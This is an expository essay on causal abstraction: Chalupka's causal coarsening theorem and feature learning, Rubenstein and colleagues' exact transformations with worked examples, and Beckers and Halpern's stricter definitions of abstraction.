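In the proof, two images with different effects can look the same in observational data only if the model's probabilities satisfy a certain polynomial equation. Chalupka and colleagues show that this equation is not true everywhere. The solutions of such a polynomial equation have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a curve takes up no area on a sheet of paper. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together also have measure zero.

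The appendix of the 2014 paper gives an exception to the theorem, with three images and a hidden common cause that has two states. When the images occur naturally, the probability that the behavior is absent is about 0.23 for two of them. When an experimenter shows those two images, the probability is 0.23 for one but 0.45 for the other. In nature, this other image mostly appears when the hidden cause is in the state that makes the behavior likely, which hides the image's own tendency to prevent the behavior. A researcher who relied on the theorem would put the two images in one group, test only one, and miss a large difference.

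If the hidden cause's two states were equally likely, instead of 46% and 54%, the observational probabilities would no longer be exactly tied but would be 0.22 and 0.25. The theorem would then apply, but a researcher with limited data could easily mistake these probabilities for equal, even though the effects of showing the images would be 0.22 and 0.49. Such near misses do not have measure zero, so the theorem offers less protection in practice than its wording suggests.

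The original version of the theorem was wrong. It took the observational partition as given and claimed that almost all models with that partition have a causal partition that coarsens it. But if two images give the target the same probabilities in observational data, they still have different effects under intervention in a typical model. In the thesis, Chalupka thanks Jiji Zhang for finding an error and states a corrected version.

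The corrected theorem takes as given the causal partition and the confounding partition, which groups images that the hidden causes produce with the same probabilities. Among models that share these two partitions, those in which the causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational partition have measure zero. Eberhardt lists further conditions, including discrete variables and no feedback from the effect to the cause.

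This version is sound, but it saves experiments only if the observational partition is already coarse. It is coarse in the bars example because all images with the same kinds of bars have the same effects and are equally likely to appear. If every image had its own pattern of association with the hidden causes, the observational partition would usually put each image in its own class, and the theorem would still be true but would save no experiments.

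Chalupka therefore assumes that images look alike in observational data because they share a mechanism, not because unrelated probabilities happen to balance. He admits that measure theory does not support this assumption, since exact equality between two effects is just as improbable as a coincidental balance. He defends it by saying that the method already assumes that nature contains macro-variables, which would produce such equalities. That premise is reasonable for a search, but because the theorem relies on it, the theorem is not evidence that macro-variables exist. Kinney and Watson add that measure-zero results matter only if the measure placed on the space of models reflects how likely the models are.

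Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous outcomes such as income. They divide the outcome into intervals and group two causes together if each interval is as likely after one cause as after the other. The grouping therefore depends on the choice of intervals. Two job programs may belong to the same group when income is divided at a single threshold, but to different groups when the intervals are narrower.

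### Learning the partitions from data

Chalupka demonstrates the five-step learning algorithm on a fictitious study of color and skin conductance, a measure of arousal. The cause is the main hue of a person's surroundings, measured on a color wheel from 0 to 360 degrees. Red hues, at both ends of this scale, raise conductance. Latitude is a hidden common cause, since warm climates both raise conductance and bring warmer colors.

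1. **Estimate the densities.** From 1,000 observations of hue and conductance, a neural network learns the probability of every level of conductance at each hue.
2. **Cluster the rows and columns.** Each hue now has a row of estimated probabilities, one for each level of conductance. A standard clustering program groups hues with similar rows. It also groups levels of conductance with similar columns, which contain their probabilities at each hue.
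3. **Merge clusters.** The true number of groups is usually unknown, so the researcher asks for too many and then merges clusters whose probabilities differ by less than a chosen threshold. The columns need rescaling before this comparison, because a small cluster has lower probabilities than a large one even if both belong to the same group.
4. **Run the experiments.** The researcher picks one hue from each observational group, places people in rooms of that color, and merges the groups whose representatives have the same effect.
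5. **Train a classifier.** A neural network learns to assign states to their causal groups, including states that were not in the original data.

In the example, the observational partition of hue has four groups, one for each quarter of the color wheel. The probability that conductance is above average in these groups is 1, 1/3, 0 and 4/5, respectively. The simulated experiments tested the hues 36, 100, 195 and 320 in 25 trials each, and conductance was above average in 22, 1, 6 and 23 of them. Merging the groups with similar experimental results leaves "red" and "not red", which is the correct answer.

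The estimates for hues 100 and 195 show how much the result depends on the threshold. Both hues have a true probability of 0.1, but the estimates were 0.04 and 0.24, so someone who did not know the true values might well have kept them separate. The clustering has similar problems. When Chalupka asked for six clusters of conductance levels, although there were really only two, the merging step produced the two correct groups plus a small false one at the boundary between them.

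In the first step, some versions of the algorithm estimate only the average effect of each cause. As Kinney and Watson point out, two causes can have the same average effect but different distributions of effects. These versions could therefore group a treatment that helps half of the patients and harms the other half with one that does nothing.

### Changing an image to change its effect

If a learned macro-variable causes a behavior, changing it should change the behavior. Chalupka and colleagues test this with a manipulator function, which takes an image and searches for the most similar image with a different causal effect. Given an image with a horizontal bar, an ideal manipulator would break the bar by changing a single pixel and leave any vertical bar intact.

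Training the manipulator takes several rounds. A neural network first learns to predict each image's causal group. The manipulator then alters a set of images until the network predicts a different group, while keeping the changes small. An experiment determines the true effects of the altered images, and the results, including the cases the network got wrong, become training data for the next round.

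The first test used the artificial images with bars and added random noise to about 3% of the pixels. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and started from observational data that the researchers had relabeled using the Causal Coarsening Theorem. At first, almost 40% of the manipulations failed to change the behavior. After 20 rounds, 6 out of 100 failed, and the manipulator left more of the irrelevant pixels unchanged. It had learned to add and remove horizontal bars and ignore the vertical ones.

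The second test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The behavior was a person's judgment that an image shows a particular digit. Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each digit, on 5,000 images each. In every round, each network altered 1,000 images, either to turn its digit into something else or to turn another digit into its own. Then 200 online workers labeled the 10,000 altered images. Five people labeled each image, and the majority determined its label.

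At first, the networks made small changes to the images that altered their own predictions but often did not convince people. The error rate fell over the rounds as the changes grew larger. Turning a 9 into a 0 that people recognize requires changing whole strokes. Chalupka and colleagues relate this to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a neural network but not a person. They suggest that their procedure could make classifiers more robust to such images.

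Only the test with the bars shows that the method can separate a cause from a spurious correlate. The MNIST labels come from people who looked at the images, so they are already the results of an experiment, as the paper acknowledges. The test with the digits shows whether the manipulator works on more realistic images, but it does not test the step from observation to causation.

### A simulated neuroscience experiment

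In both image tests, the researchers specified the behavior in advance. Chalupka also simulated an experiment in which the algorithm had to find the macro-variables on both sides. The images again contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, plus random noise. The response comes from 100 simulated neurons. If there is a horizontal bar, half of the neurons produce a joint pulse of activity after about 100 milliseconds, with probability 0.8. If there is a vertical bar, the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. The two mechanisms work independently, which gives these probabilities:

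| Bars in the image | No response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Pulse and rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| horizontal only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| vertical only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| both | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The other 50 neurons do not respond to the images. Half of the time they fire in their own rhythm, as if the experimenter had accidentally placed some electrodes in a part of the brain not involved in vision. Chalupka generated 10,000 images, 2,500 of each kind, and recorded a response to each. He shuffled the order of the neurons so the algorithm could not use a neuron's position to identify which group it belonged to. The shuffled recordings are hard to tell apart by eye.

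The algorithm recovered the four kinds of images and the four kinds of responses. It did not make a category of the unrelated neurons' rhythm, although this is one of the most conspicuous patterns in the recordings and a program that clustered them by similarity could easily have done so. Causal feature learning groups responses by how likely they are after each image. A pulse with the rhythm and a pulse without it are equally likely after any given image, so they belong to the same effect.

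This example depends on the unrelated rhythm occurring exactly half of the time. If it occurred 30% of the time, a pulse without it would be more than twice as likely as a pulse with it, whatever the image. The definition would then treat these as separate outcomes, because it requires equal probabilities. The algorithm would still tend to merge them, because it rescales the columns before comparing them. The algorithm seems better than the definition in this case, since the images don't cause a difference that is the same for all of them.

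Chalupka's images were assigned at random, so there was no confounding and the Causal Coarsening Theorem was not used. He also concedes that the data were ideal, because only someone who already knew the relevant features could have prepared equal numbers of the four kinds of images. A real experimenter would have to use a broad range of images and hope they included the features that matter.

### Subsidiary variables

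A neuroscientist would probably say that in this system horizontal bars cause pulses and vertical bars cause rhythms. This description is coarser than the full partition, which has four causes and four effects. Chalupka calls such coarser variables subsidiary variables, and requires that all the causes in a group give the same probabilities for the coarser effects and that different groups give different probabilities.

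"Horizontal bars cause pulses" meets both conditions. The probability of a pulse is 0.8 if the image has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not it has a vertical bar. "Vertical bars cause pulses" fails because showing an image with a vertical bar is an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol to Medium. The probability of a pulse is then 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't.

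Eberhardt describes finding subsidiary variables by deliberately coarsening the effect and then merging all causes that no longer differ in how likely they make it. Suppose we only care whether the neurons respond at all. The probability of a response is 0 with no bars, 0.8 with either kind of bar alone and 0.96 with both. We therefore merge the two images with one kind of bar, so the number of kinds of bars is a valid macro-variable for this effect, though it would not be valid for pulses.

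The search has to consider every way of grouping the effects, so Chalupka's algorithm is practical only for small partitions.

In a table with arbitrary probabilities, merging effects would almost never make two causes equivalent, so most systems have no subsidiary causes. Finding some is therefore a strong sign that a system contains separate mechanisms. Chalupka calls two subsidiary causes non-interacting if the probabilities of their effects multiply. The bars are non-interacting, since the probability of a pulse and a rhythm together is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

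Causal feature learning can thus describe one system at several levels, each with unambiguous interventions. Eberhardt still considers the fundamental causal partition privileged, because it keeps all the causal information in the detailed system and nothing else. A subsidiary description omits some of this information by design. For example, someone who knows only how horizontal bars affect pulses cannot work out when the rhythm will occur.

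## When is a high-level causal model an exact transformation of a low-level one?

Causal feature learning groups the states of one cause and one effect. Most scientific models have more than two variables, and an experimenter may set several at once, including the effects. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore compare whole structural causal models. Their test checks a coarse model that somebody has already proposed.

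### The definition

An ordinary statistical model with fixed parameters gives one probability distribution. A structural causal model gives a family of distributions, one for each allowed intervention, including the "null intervention" of leaving the system alone. Two functions connect the detailed model's family to the coarse model's:

- The state map τ (tau) sends each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one, for example by taking an average.
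- The intervention map ω (omega) sends each allowed intervention on the detailed model to an allowed intervention on the coarse one.

The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

τ(P_low under do(i)) = P_high under do(ω(i))

The left side is the distribution we get by intervening on the detailed model and then coarse-graining the outcome. The right side is the distribution given by the coarse model alone. The map ω must also preserve order, as explained below. It must be surjective too, meaning that every high-level intervention has at least one low-level counterpart. Otherwise the coarse model could contain interventions that nobody can carry out.

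Suppose the coarse model of the room with two light bulbs and a window records only N, the number of bulbs that are on, and whether the room is light. If the only allowed intervention is to remove both bulbs, this model is exact. Removing them corresponds to do(N = 0), and in both models the room is then light only if there is daylight. If we may also remove just the first bulb, the model is no longer exact, because it has no matching intervention. Removing the first bulb makes N equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, but setting N would give it a single value, and leaving the room alone would make N equal to 2 a quarter of the time.

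Beckers and Halpern explain the condition as a requirement that two ways of getting from a low-level intervention to a distribution over high-level outcomes give the same result. Rubenstein and colleagues draw it as a diagram with two rows. In the top row, arrows lead from the detailed model's undisturbed distribution to its distribution after an intervention i, and from there to its distribution after an intervention j, which sets everything that i sets and more. The bottom row has the coarse model's three corresponding distributions, and τ maps each distribution in the top row to the one below it. The diagram "commutes", meaning that intervening in the detailed model and then applying τ gives the same distribution as applying τ first and then making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. A physicist can thus work out what heating does to the molecules of a gas and then compute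 the temperature and pressure, or reason about temperature and pressure directly, and get the same answer.

Exact transformations are transitive. If a model of brain regions is an exact transformation of a model of neurons, and a model of the whole motor system is an exact transformation of the model of brain regions, then the motor system model is also an exact transformation of the neuron model.

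*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still uses the definition to specify when a high-level model captures low-level effects faithfully. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) classify exact transformations as "upward" abstractions because ω runs from the low level to the high level. That direction makes sense for specific interventions, since there are typically many low-level ways to carry out one high-level intervention.

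### Why the intervention map must preserve order

Some interventions extend others. Removing both bulbs, for example, extends removing only the first. Rubenstein and colleagues write i ≤ j if j sets all the variables that i sets, to the same values, and possibly sets others too. The map ω preserves order if ω(i) ≤ ω(j) whenever i ≤ j. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which setting A, B and C at the low level corresponds to setting X and Z at the high level. If we also set D, the corresponding high-level intervention can set an additional variable, but it cannot release Z or change its value.

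Without this requirement, a coarse model could reproduce every distribution and still be wrong about whether anybody had intervened. In the paper's Example 7, the detailed model has three variables:

X₁ = E₁, X₂ = −E₁, X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + E₃

E₁ and E₃ are random noise, and X₂ always cancels X₁. The coarse model has variables Y₁ for the sum X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ for X₃. Its equations are Y₁ = F₁ and Y₂ = Y₁ + F₂, where F₁ is distributed like E₁ and F₂ like E₃.

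| Intervention on the detailed model | X₁ + X₂ | X₃ | Intervention on the coarse model with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | E₃ | do(Y₁ = 0) |
| do(X₂ = 0) | E₁ | E₁ + E₃ | none |
| do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0) | 0 | E₃ | do(Y₁ = 0) |

The distributions agree in all three rows, but the mapping sends no intervention on the low-level system to do(Y₁ = 0), and sends setting X₂ to no intervention on the high-level system. Order preservation rules this out. No intervention comes before do(X₂ = 0) in the low-level order, so do(Y₁ = 0) would have to come before no intervention in the high-level order, and it does not.

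Requiring only that the null intervention map to the null intervention would not be enough. In Example 8, X₁ is always 1 and X₂ is random. Setting X₂ to 0 makes their sum 1, which corresponds to do(Y₁ = 1), and setting both to 0 corresponds to do(Y₁ = 0). An experimenter already holding X₂ at 0 can move to the second intervention at the low level by also intervening on X₁, but at the high level must release Y₁ from 1 before setting it to 0. This seems less serious than Example 7, because the coarse model gives the right distribution after each step and a sum can be expected to change when one of its parts does. Order preservation matters here only to someone who wants to build up interventions one at a time in the coarse model.

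The 2017 definition requires only that some suitable ω exist, whereas *Causal Abstraction* (2023) applies the test to a particular pair of maps. The 2023 version is more useful to an experimenter, who needs to know which high-level intervention a given action corresponds to.

### The averaging theorem

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the mean of the causes and the mean of the effects form an exact macro-model if every cause has the same total effect. Their theorem covers n causes, W₁ to Wₙ, and m effects, Z₁ to Zₘ, where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. The weights form a matrix with one row per effect and one column per cause, so the sum of a column is the total amount that one unit of that cause adds to the effects. The condition is that every column has the same sum, a.

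Here is a case with two causes and two effects:

Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂ + F₁
Z₂ = 2W₁ + F₂

W₁ adds 1 to the first effect and 2 to the second, while W₂ adds 3 to the first and nothing to the second. The columns are quite different, but both sum to 3. Adding the two equations gives

Z₁ + Z₂ = 3(W₁ + W₂) + F₁ + F₂

and dividing by 2 gives

mean of Z = 3 × (mean of W) + mean of F

Setting the mean of W to 1 raises the mean of Z by 3, regardless of which individual values of W₁ and W₂ produce that mean.

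In general, the sum of the effects is a times the sum of the causes, plus noise. The sum of the causes is n times their mean, and the mean of the effects is their sum divided by m. The coefficient relating the two means is therefore an/m, which in this example is 3 × 2/2 = 3.

The 2017 paper prints a/m instead, both in the theorem and in its proof, while Beckers and Halpern give an/m when they restate the result. The derivation shows that an/m is correct. Replacing the sum of the causes with their mean drops the factor n, and the two formulas agree only when there is a single cause or when a is zero. With a/m, the macro-model in the example would predict that the mean of Z rises by 1.5 instead of 3, so it would not be an exact transformation of the low-level model. The error doesn't affect the main claim that equal column sums make an exact macro-model possible.

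The theorem allows any joint distribution for the noise, so hidden common causes can affect both W and Z, provided that the macro-model's noise terms keep the dependence between the detailed model's averaged noise terms. Interventions are much more restricted. An experimenter may set only all of the causes, all of the effects, both groups or nothing.

### When averages fail

Suppose W₂ also adds 1 to the second effect, so that Z₂ = 2W₁ + W₂ + F₂. The column sums are now 3 and 4. The table compares the two systems without the noise terms.

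| W₁, W₂ | Mean of W | Mean of Z if the column sums are 3 and 3 | Mean of Z if the column sums are 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the altered system, "set the mean of W to 1" is an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states more generally that if τ merges two interventions with different effects in the detailed model, no high-level model can be consistent with both.

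Huang proves a closely related condition for averages over a zone. If every place counts equally and an experimenter may choose a value for each place, Huang's condition is the special case of equal column sums in which each cause affects only the outcome in its own place.

In *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, Weichwald and Peters (2020) warn that the cholesterol problem can also arise in the brain, for example if a researcher averages neural activity that delays a person's motor response with activity that raises attention. Neuroscientists routinely work with such aggregates, because even a single voxel, the smallest volume a brain scan distinguishes, reflects the activity of thousands of neurons.

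Equal column sums are not enough for an exact transformation if an experimenter may set single components. In the original two-by-two system, suppose somebody sets W₁ to 1 and leaves W₂ to vary at random. The mean of W still varies, so this intervention does not set the mean. It also differs from leaving the system alone, except by coincidence. The map ω therefore has no high-level intervention to assign to it, just as it had none for the removal of one light bulb.

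This failure is milder than the one with unequal column sums. The equation linking the two means still holds after an intervention sets W₁, so the macro-model correctly describes how the mean of Z depends on the mean of W. It only lacks an intervention that changes a variable's distribution without fixing its value. Lorenz and Tull's framework allows more general interventions than fixing values, which suggests a way around this restriction.

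Tsao and colleagues point out a related ambiguity in what it means to set an aggregate. It can mean fixing each component, or enforcing only the total while the components keep responding to their own causes. The averaging theorem covers only the case where every component is fixed.

### Leaving variables out

Every causal model omits something. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that two kinds of omission are exact transformations.

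A modeller can drop any variable that does not affect other variables in the model, even if experimenters set it. The map ω deletes the dropped variable from every intervention, so an intervention that sets only that variable becomes no intervention in the smaller model.

In a model without cycles, a modeller can also drop any variable that no allowed intervention sets, by replacing it in the other equations with the right-hand side of its own equation. For example, if a drug acts through a chain of chemical reactions, a model of the drug and the symptom can leave out the reactions as long as nobody intervenes on them.

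If we remove air pressure, the common cause, from a model of barometers and rain, the noise terms for the needle and the rain will depend on each other. The smaller model still correctly predicts that moving the needle does not change the weather. But many textbook definitions of structural causal models require independent noise terms, and this theorem would be false under those definitions. We also could not remove air pressure if somebody could set it.

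Together, the two results explain why researchers can study part of a system without modelling the rest of the world. They can ignore downstream effects, absorb intermediate steps into the equations and treat outside influences as noise.

### Equilibria and cyclic models

The last family of examples replaces a process that unfolds over time with a model of the state in which it settles. Suppose two quantities influence each other from one time step to the next:

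new X₁ = 0.5 × old X₂ + E₁
new X₂ = 0.5 × old X₁ + E₂

The noise terms E₁ and E₂ are random, but they keep the same values at every step. The influence halves each time it passes from one variable to the other, so the system settles down. Once it has, the old and new values are equal, which gives

Y₁ = 0.5Y₂ + E₁
Y₂ = 0.5Y₁ + E₂

This model is cyclic because each variable causes the other. If E₁ = 1 and E₂ = 0, the system settles at Y₁ = 4/3 and Y₂ = 2/3. If an experimenter holds the first variable at 2 for all time, the second settles at 1. The cyclic model gives the same answer if we replace its first equation with Y₁ = 2.

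Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for any number of variables, provided the linear dynamics are a contraction, meaning each step brings any two states closer together. The state map τ takes the system's whole history to its limit, and the allowed interventions hold chosen variables constant for all time.

The result helps make sense of cyclic causal models, which are otherwise puzzling because a variable cannot come both before and after another. In the detailed model, every arrow runs from one time step to the next, so there are no cycles. Cycles appear only when we leave out time. A cyclic model can therefore describe a process that settles quickly compared with changes in its surroundings.

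The assumption of constant noise is essential. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, study a process in which X affects the next value of Y, both variables depend on their own previous values, and fresh noise arrives at every step:

new X = α × old X + noise
new Y = β × old X + γ × old Y + noise

Observing X and Y at the same moment gives a slope of αβ/(1 − αγ), whereas holding X at a new value for all time changes Y with a slope of β/(1 − γ). With α = γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the slopes are 2/3 and 2. A model in which X simply causes Y cannot give both slopes unless it adds a hidden common cause.

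The mismatch arises because the observation concerns one moment while the intervention concerns all of them. Janzing and colleagues remove it by replacing the current value of X with a weighted sum of its past values that gives recent values more weight. The transformation is exact with this macro-variable and Y, so the time-series example fails because its macro-variable was poorly chosen, not because of the noise alone.

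Other systems can settle in different states depending on where they start. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) analyzes a basic chemical reaction in which an enzyme binds to a substance, converts it into a product and is then free again. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes, so the equilibrium depends on the initial amount. Setting all rates of change to zero gives equations that do not contain this amount, and many different states satisfy them. Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model of the four concentrations can fully represent the equilibria and their dependence on the starting state. They propose a more general kind of model that can also include constraints such as the fixed total of enzyme. Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem because a contraction ends in the same state wherever it starts.

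*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes later work that extended equilibrium models to other kinds of dynamics. The paper favors representing time explicitly for physical systems in which influences take time to travel, though it does not reject cyclic models.

### Which interventions, and which transformation?

Rubenstein and colleagues stress that exactness depends on which interventions are allowed. None of their examples would remain exact if experimenters could make any intervention they liked. The averaging theorem fails if experimenters can set a single component, and a modeller can't drop an intermediate variable that experimenters can set. The equilibrium model has no counterpart for an intervention that pushes a variable up and down forever, because the system then never settles.

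Whether the coarse model is exact therefore depends on the list of allowed interventions, but once that list is fixed, it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. If the only allowed "intervention" is to leave the system alone, a coarse model only has to reproduce the observed distribution, and a model with its causal arrows reversed can do that just as well. Even unrelated models can satisfy the definition when the list is short enough, which is one reason others proposed stricter versions.

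A long list of allowed interventions creates the opposite problem. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that the effects of real interventions on macro-variables often depend heavily on how people carry them out, which makes even a weak valid consistency condition hard to find. In its example, X₁ affects Y₁, but Y₂ affects X₂. Raising the average of the Xs therefore changes the average of the Ys if it is done through X₁, but not through X₂. Similarly, raising the average of the Ys changes the average of the Xs only if it is done through Y₂, so neither average is straightforwardly the cause of the other. A modeller could restore exactness by allowing changes in X₁ and Y₁ only in some fixed combination with X₂ and Y₂, but the model would be of little use to people who act in other ways.

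The definition also does not specify which exact transformation to prefer. Any model is an exact transformation of itself. In the two-by-two example, the model with the two means is also exact, and so is a smaller model with only the mean of W, because the mean of Z affects nothing and can be dropped. All three models satisfy the definition, although the last no longer contains any effect.

Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge they give no criterion for choosing. They suggest their framework might help extend the methods of Chalupka and colleagues, which do select a particular grouping, to continuous variables. They also describe a more modest use. A researcher often has a fixed measuring device, such as a thermometer or a brain scanner, which already determines τ. The researcher can then test whether the model fitted to its readings has a causal interpretation consistent with the underlying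 system.

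## Why were stricter definitions of causal abstraction proposed?

The definition of an exact transformation lets the modeller choose the state map τ, the allowed interventions, the map ω that pairs them across the two models, and the probabilities of the outside influences. Beckers and Halpern show that, with some choices, a coarse model can count as an exact transformation of a detailed one even if the two are unrelated. They remove these freedoms step by step, each time in response to an example in which a bad model meets the definition.

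### Convenient probabilities

Any two models, such as one of a thermostat and one of an election, are exact transformations of each other if the only allowed intervention is to leave the system alone and the outside influences have fixed values. Each model is then certain to be in one particular state. The map τ can therefore send every state of the thermostat to the one state that the election is certain to be in, and a second map can do the same in the other direction.

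The underlying problem is that an exact transformation only has to be right in circumstances with a positive probability. For example, suppose a lamp lights up if its switch is on and there is power. A coarse model leaves out the power, so the lamp in it lights up whenever the switch is on. If the power never fails, this model is an exact transformation of the detailed one.

Beckers and Halpern call a complete setting of the outside influences a context. They define a uniform transformation as one that works for every probability distribution over the detailed model's contexts: for each of them, some distribution over the coarse model's contexts must make the transformation exact. For any countable list of interventions, they prove that this is equivalent to matching the two models context by context. There must be a map τ_U from detailed contexts to coarse contexts such that, for every context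 u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_low(u, i)) = M_high(τ_U(u), ω(i))

M(u, i) is the state of model M in context u after intervention i. The condition contains no probabilities, so it depends only on the equations. The lamp model fails it because, in a context without power, turning on the switch leaves the detailed lamp dark, whereas the coarse lamp always lights. This standard is demanding, since it rejects a model that most people would happily use in a house with reliable power.

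The new definition does not exclude the pair of the thermostat and the election, although Beckers and Halpern say it does. The τ for this pair maps every state of the detailed model to the same state of the coarse model, so a single context of the coarse model gives the right answer whatever the detailed context is. A later requirement, that τ must reach every state of the coarse model, excludes the pair.

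### Letting the state map choose the interventions

The next example relies on the freedom to choose ω. Two models have the same two variables, X₁ and X₂, each of which is 0 or 1. In the connected model, X₁ determines X₂, so X₂ = X₁. In the unconnected model, each variable depends only on its own outside influence. The allowed interventions set X₁ in the connected model and set both variables to the same value in the unconnected one, so the two variables always end up equal. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω pairs do(X₁ = 1) with do(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1), each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link.

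Neither list includes leaving the system alone. If we add that to both, the unconnected model no longer transforms into the connected one, because its variables sometimes differ. The connected model still transforms into the unconnected one, so a model that omits a real causal link can still count as a description of a system that has it.

Here ω does something that τ gives no reason for. If τ leaves every state unchanged, do(X₁ = 1) ought to correspond to do(X₁ = 1). Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. An intervention fixes some variables and leaves the others open. To find its counterpart:

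1. Collect all the detailed states that agree with the intervention, including combinations that the equations would never produce.
2. Apply τ to each of them.
3. Look for a coarse intervention that leaves open exactly the resulting set of coarse states.

At most one such coarse intervention exists. If none exists, the detailed intervention has no counterpart and is not allowed on the list.

In the example of the 99 voters and two advertisements, the coarse model has the same advertisements, the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 people, and whether the proposition passes.

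| Intervention on the detailed model | What it leaves open in the coarse model | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Run the first advertisement | every state in which that advertisement runs | run the first advertisement |
| Fix all 33 votes in group 1, with 20 yes votes | every state in which group 1 has 20 yes votes | set group 1 to 20 |
| Fix one group 1 member's vote as yes | every state in which group 1 has 1 to 33 yes votes | none |
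| Set the overall count to 60 | every state in which the proposition passes | set the result to "passes" |

Fixing a single vote has no coarse counterpart because it rules out only a group total of 0, leaving 33 of the 34 totals open. A coarse intervention on the group would leave only one total open, and any other coarse intervention would leave all 34 open. The rule that nobody may change a single vote, which the modeller had to impose in the first section, now follows from τ.

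A group of 33 can cast 20 yes votes in about 573 million ways. These all have the same effect on the result because it depends only on the three group totals, so setting a group's total is not an ambiguous manipulation.

Beckers and Halpern group people who respond alike to the advertisements, such as "soccer moms", but groups can pass the test without this similarity. In Lorenz and Tull's version, the coarse equation for a group adds up its members' votes, given the advertisements and the outside influences on all 33 people. This works for any three groups, including groups formed by surname. Passing the test shows that the totals are enough to determine the result, but not that the groups are a natural way to divide the electorate.

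One more example motivates the full definition. Any model can be enlarged with a new variable that is always 1 but would disrupt all the other equations if it were 0. The enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, with a τ that adds "new variable = 1" to every state. This supposed abstraction is more detailed than the original and describes possibilities that the original lacks.

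The definition of a τ-abstraction rules out all of these cases, including the lamp. It derives ω from τ, requires every coarse state to be the image of some detailed state, and requires a context map like τ_U that reaches every coarse context. The enlarged model fails because no state of the original corresponds to "new variable = 0".

### Strong abstraction

A modeller can still make a τ-abstraction easier to achieve by keeping the list of interventions short. Strong abstraction prevents this by requiring that every intervention on the coarse model have at least one counterpart in the detailed model, and that the list include every detailed intervention that has a counterpart.

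Beckers and Halpern's example of a useful model that fails this test describes an object by its kinetic and potential energy. The detailed variables are velocity v, height h and mass m, and τ computes

K = ½mv² and P = 9.81mh

Setting only the mass leaves the speed v and the height h open, so any combination of energies is still possible. By the rule above, setting the mass therefore corresponds to no intervention in the coarse model. But a 1 kg object moving at 1 m/s at a height of 1 m has a kinetic energy of 0.5 joules and a potential energy of 9.81 joules, and setting its mass to 2 kg doubles both. The coarse model would need two different pairs of energies for the same case, in which nobody intervenes.

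If we drop interventions on mass alone and allow only those that set all three variables, the energy model is a τ-abstraction again. We could also allow do(v = 0), which stops the object, because it sets the kinetic energy to zero and leaves the potential energy unchanged.

Averages have the same problem, which Beckers and Halpern overlook. They treat the averaging model of Rubenstein and colleagues as a strong abstraction because they think that only interventions on all the causes, all the effects or both have counterparts in the coarse model. This is not true if the variables can take any real value. Suppose there are two causes and we set W₁ to 1. The mean of the causes can still be anything because W₂ is not fixed, so the definition matches this intervention with no intervention on the coarse model. In most contexts, however, setting W₁ changes the mean. Taken literally, the definition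 therefore excludes the averaging model unless we disallow interventions on single components, and then the model is only a τ-abstraction. The voting model does not have this problem because each vote is 0 or 1, so fixing one vote always rules out a possible total.

Other models fail to be strong abstractions because their variables are not independent of each other. Suppose that, in a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, one macro-variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can differ by at most 2,500, and an experimenter cannot set one without restricting the other. If the coarse states include only the possible pairs of counts, the model is a τ-abstraction, but an experimenter has to set both counts at once. A single variable that counts the black pixels in either half gives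 a strong abstraction.

### Constructive abstraction and a conjecture

Beckers and Halpern's last definition, constructive abstraction, adds a condition on the form of τ. The modeller must be able to sort the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, and compute each coarse variable from its own group alone. Variables that the coarse model ignores go into a leftover group. The voting model is constructive. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice.

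They also conjecture, but have not proved, that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical assumptions. The condition would then be almost redundant.

One of their examples shows why this is plausible. Three independent variables are each 0 or 1. The coarse variable Y₁ is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and Y₂ is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1, so both depend on X₃. Setting X₃ to 0 still leaves every combination of Y₁ and Y₂ possible, so it counts as no intervention on the coarse variables. But if X₃ would otherwise have been 1 and the other two are 0, setting X₃ to 0 changes both coarse variables from 1 to 0. Mass causes the same problem in the energy model because both energies depend on it. These examples suggest that a shared variable may always have this effect.

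In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of the paper, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued against the conjecture. A physicist can describe a fluid by the position and momentum of each particle, or by the density of mass and momentum at each place. The two descriptions contain the same information. A coarse fluid model fits the description by place, since each coarse region has its own group of places, but it does not fit the description by particle, because which particles are in a region depends on their positions. Wentworth concluded that a constructive abstraction cannot accommodate such a change of description.

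In a reply below the post, a commenter, apparently Wentworth, withdraws the example because it is not a τ-abstraction. It certainly cannot be a strong one, because to fix the density in one region, an experimenter would have to fix whether each particle is inside it. An intervention can do this only by fixing the position of every particle, which also fixes the density everywhere else. Another commenter, who was doing research with Eberhardt, had also thought the conjecture obviously false, but every counterexample they tried was either cyclic or not strong.

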